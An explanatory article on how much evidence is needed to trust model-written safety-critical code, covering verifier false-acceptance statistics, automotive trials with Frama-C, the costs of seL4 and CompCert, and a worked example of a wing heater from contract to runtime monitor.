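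The billion-hour target officially excludes software faults. Littlewood and Strigini think it unreasonable to exempt software when engineers quantify every other risk. DO-178C relies instead on objectives for the development process. It gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, because its writers had no confidence in the available methods. But *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, most strongly at SIL 4, while acknowledging that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

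### How many wrong programs would a verifier have to catch?

The same bound applies to a model-based verifier, where each trial is a wrong program and each failure is a false acceptance. The table shows how many wrong programs a test needs for 95% confidence that the false acceptance rate f is below a given limit.

| Limit on f | No wrong program accepted | One accepted | Two accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
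| 1% | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

Published tests are far smaller than safety-critical software requires. The coding agent that caught all 157 buggy programs in Farrag's study could still have a false acceptance rate of up to 1.9%. Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 4 of Mahmud's 114 buggy hardware modules, so its rate could be as high as about 8%.

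A false acceptance rate doesn't measure how often software fails, because a wrong program may fail every time it runs or once in a century. A developer could instead claim that the software contains no faults. Suppose a system has 10,000 functions, 90% of the candidates for each are correct, and the verifier accepts 95% of the correct ones. If the false acceptance rate f is 0.1%, about one accepted function in 8,600 is wrong, so the system has roughly a 70% chance of containing at least one wrong function. Lowering that chance to 10% requires an f of about 0.009%. To support that figure, the verifier would have to be tested on about 33,000 wrong programs and accept none of them.

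By Littlewood and Strigini's calculation, a rate of 10^-9 failures per hour gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a 10% chance of at least one failure over 30 years. A 10% chance that a function is faulty is a quite different risk, because a faulty function might fail in the fleet's first week and then again every week.

The faults in the 33,000 programs would also have to resemble those in the real candidates and differ from one another, because near-copies of one mistake count as little more than one trial. The labels would have to be almost perfect. If one in a thousand of the programs labeled incorrect were actually correct, a perfect verifier would accept those 33 programs and appear to have failed.

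The bound no longer applies once the verifier, its prompt or the code-writing model changes. A new code-writing model makes different mistakes, and Iyengar found that stronger models' mistakes pass the same tests more often. Evidence from operating hours has the same limitation. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can do unlimited damage to reliability, so after each fix the developer needs another long run without failures to regain the earlier confidence. An agent that patches its code every night would never accumulate many hours on any one version.

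### Trials in vehicles

Most published trials that formally check model-written safety-critical code come from road vehicles, and several involve Scania. Patil and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo rewrite three small modules from Scania's trucks, each in a single attempt, using seven combinations of prose and formal requirements. They then used the verifier Frama-C to check the C code against contracts written by hand from the prose requirements.

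| Module | Lines in Scania's version | Programs fully verified, of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Steering fluid warning | 200 | 1 |
| Brake lights | 400 | 1 |
| Backup power steering | 150 | 10 |

The paper's conclusion lists only two of the modules as verified, although its results include a complete proof for every module. The researchers also tried to show that the generated programs behaved like Scania's own, but never succeeded. A comparison tool sorted five verified versions of the backup steering module into three groups of programs it matched as equivalent, which Patil and colleagues take as a sign that the contract allowed more than one behaviour. The tool can fail to match equivalent programs if their structure differs too much, so the number of groups may be too high.

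A larger trial, *Generating Safety-Critical Automotive C-programs using LLMs with Formal Verification* (Sevenhuijsen, Patil and colleagues, 2025), used ten models and four ways of prompting them. Of the 800 programs generated for each of three industrial modules, 540 passed verification for one module, 59 for another and 46 for the third. Even a 6% success rate can be useful, because a developer needs only one verified program and can discard the rest. Some programs broke other industry rules, for example by reading an input more than once when only a single read was allowed.

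A function's contract usually doesn't cover such rules. Amilon, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues (2026), in *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code*, point out that code can meet its contract and still make a forbidden call to a function in another module. They wrote 17 rules about how modules interact, based partly on violations in model-written code, and built a checker for some of them. A second kind of contract lists which outside functions a module may call and in what order, such as setting up a sensor before reading it. In preliminary experiments, two popular models wrote modules that passed all the checks, including Frama-C's.

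Kirchner and Knoll (2025), in *Generating Automotive Code*, had models write an adaptive cruise control system in C++ and revise it using feedback from static verification, tests and simulation. None of these trials put the code in a vehicle on the road, and a full safety assessment would require much more.

### What seL4 and CompCert cost

In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but had not yet done so for any. Two later projects came close to achieving this.

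In 2009, the seL4 microkernel's developers published a proof that its code, about 8,700 lines of C, meets its specification. The proof was about 200,000 lines long. Verification took twenty person-years, roughly half of which went into reusable tools and methods, and the developers estimated that a similar kernel would take six. The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler was correct. In 2013, researchers removed this assumption by automatically checking that the machine code from an ordinary compiler matched the C.

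CompCert, a verified C compiler, addresses the same gap by ensuring that what a developer proves about the source code also holds for the compiled program. Its original version took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of code and proof, and the programs it compiled ran about 12% slower than those from the GCC compiler at a common optimisation setting. The engine maker MTU has used it for the control software of emergency generators in nuclear power plants. The compiler still had to go through qualification, even with the proof.

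Agents can now write much longer proofs in weeks, but the people who wrote the seL4 and CompCert specifications spent years getting to know them. A developer who has a model write both the specification and the proof avoids the twenty person-years of work but doesn't gain the same knowledge of the specification.

### One function from contract to monitor

Suppose eight sensors on a wing report temperatures in tenths of a degree, and a heater must come on when all eight are below zero. The software finds the largest reading and turns the heater on if that reading is negative. If the software used the faulty largest-element function, the heater would never come on, because that function never returns a negative number.

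The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends starting from an explicit claim, because no system is dependable in every respect. The claim here is that the heater comes on within a tenth of a second of all eight readings falling below zero. The table shows what a model can contribute at each stage and where the evidence for the claim must come from.

| Stage | What a model can do | What counts as evidence |
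|---|---|---|
| Contract | Draft it and look for missing clauses | Independent human review |
| Code and proof | Write both and rank the candidates | A qualified formal verifier's acceptance |
| Compiled code | Help write a proof about it | A verified compiler, or a checked match between source and machine code |
| Hardware test | Suggest inputs | Measured results on the real processor |
| Runtime monitor | Draft it | The same review, proof and tests as for other safety code |

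The function has the usual contract for a maximum, which requires the result to be one of the readings and no reading to exceed it. Reviewers face harder questions about the wing, such as how to handle a broken sensor. It might report 9999, which would keep the heater off in freezing weather, so the requirement needs a rule for implausible readings. A model may well suggest adding one, but someone who knows the sensors has to choose the rule.

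A model can write a hundred candidate programs with proofs, and another model can choose the order in which to check them. Ranking is the best place for an unqualified model because a bad ranking only wastes computing time. The developer doesn't have to claim anything about the ranking model's accuracy.

The proof also has to use the same kind of numbers as the processor. Dafny's integers have no size limit, while the processor may store each reading in 16 bits. A proof about the C code itself, such as one made with Frama-C, can account for that limit.

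**Compiled code.** For a function this small, the developer could compile it with CompCert or have an engineer compare the machine code with the source line by line. For a large program, an automatic comparison like the one used for seL4 is more realistic. A model's statement that the machine code matches the source would add nothing to the file, but a mismatch it points out is worth investigating.

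**Hardware test.** Engineers next put the processor and sensors in a cold chamber. At −10 °C, each sensor should report −100. If the sensor's driver software treats the 16-bit value as unsigned, the function receives 65,436, correctly returns it as the largest reading, and the heater stays off. The proof is still valid because the fault is in the function's input. The engineers also measure timing. Scania's trucks run each module every 10 milliseconds. On a similar schedule, a function that sometimes takes 12 milliseconds would be a failure even if its answers were always right.

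A **runtime monitor** is a small program that watches the system in use and switches to a safe action when something is wrong. Aviation has a standard practice for this approach, ASTM F3269. Here the monitor can check the two clauses of the contract after every call and turn the heater on if either fails. If the faulty function got this far and returned 0 for [-30, -10], the monitor would detect that 0 isn't one of the readings and correctly turn the heater on.

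Monitoring works well when an answer is easier to check than to produce and a safe fallback exists. Turning on a heater is a safe fallback because running it unnecessarily only wastes some power, but a flight-control program can't simply stop. The monitor also has only the data the software receives. If the driver returns 65,436, both clauses of the specification still hold, so detecting the fault requires a limit on plausible temperatures or a separate sensor.

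A monitor can make a low failure rate easier to argue for, but the monitor's own miss rate also needs statistical evidence. If the function fails once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses one failure in 100,000, dangerous failures occur at 10^-9 per hour. To support that miss rate by testing alone, the developer would have to show that the monitor catches every one of about 300,000 failures like the function's own. Proving that the monitor checks both clauses correctly would take much less work and would cover every failure that violates them.
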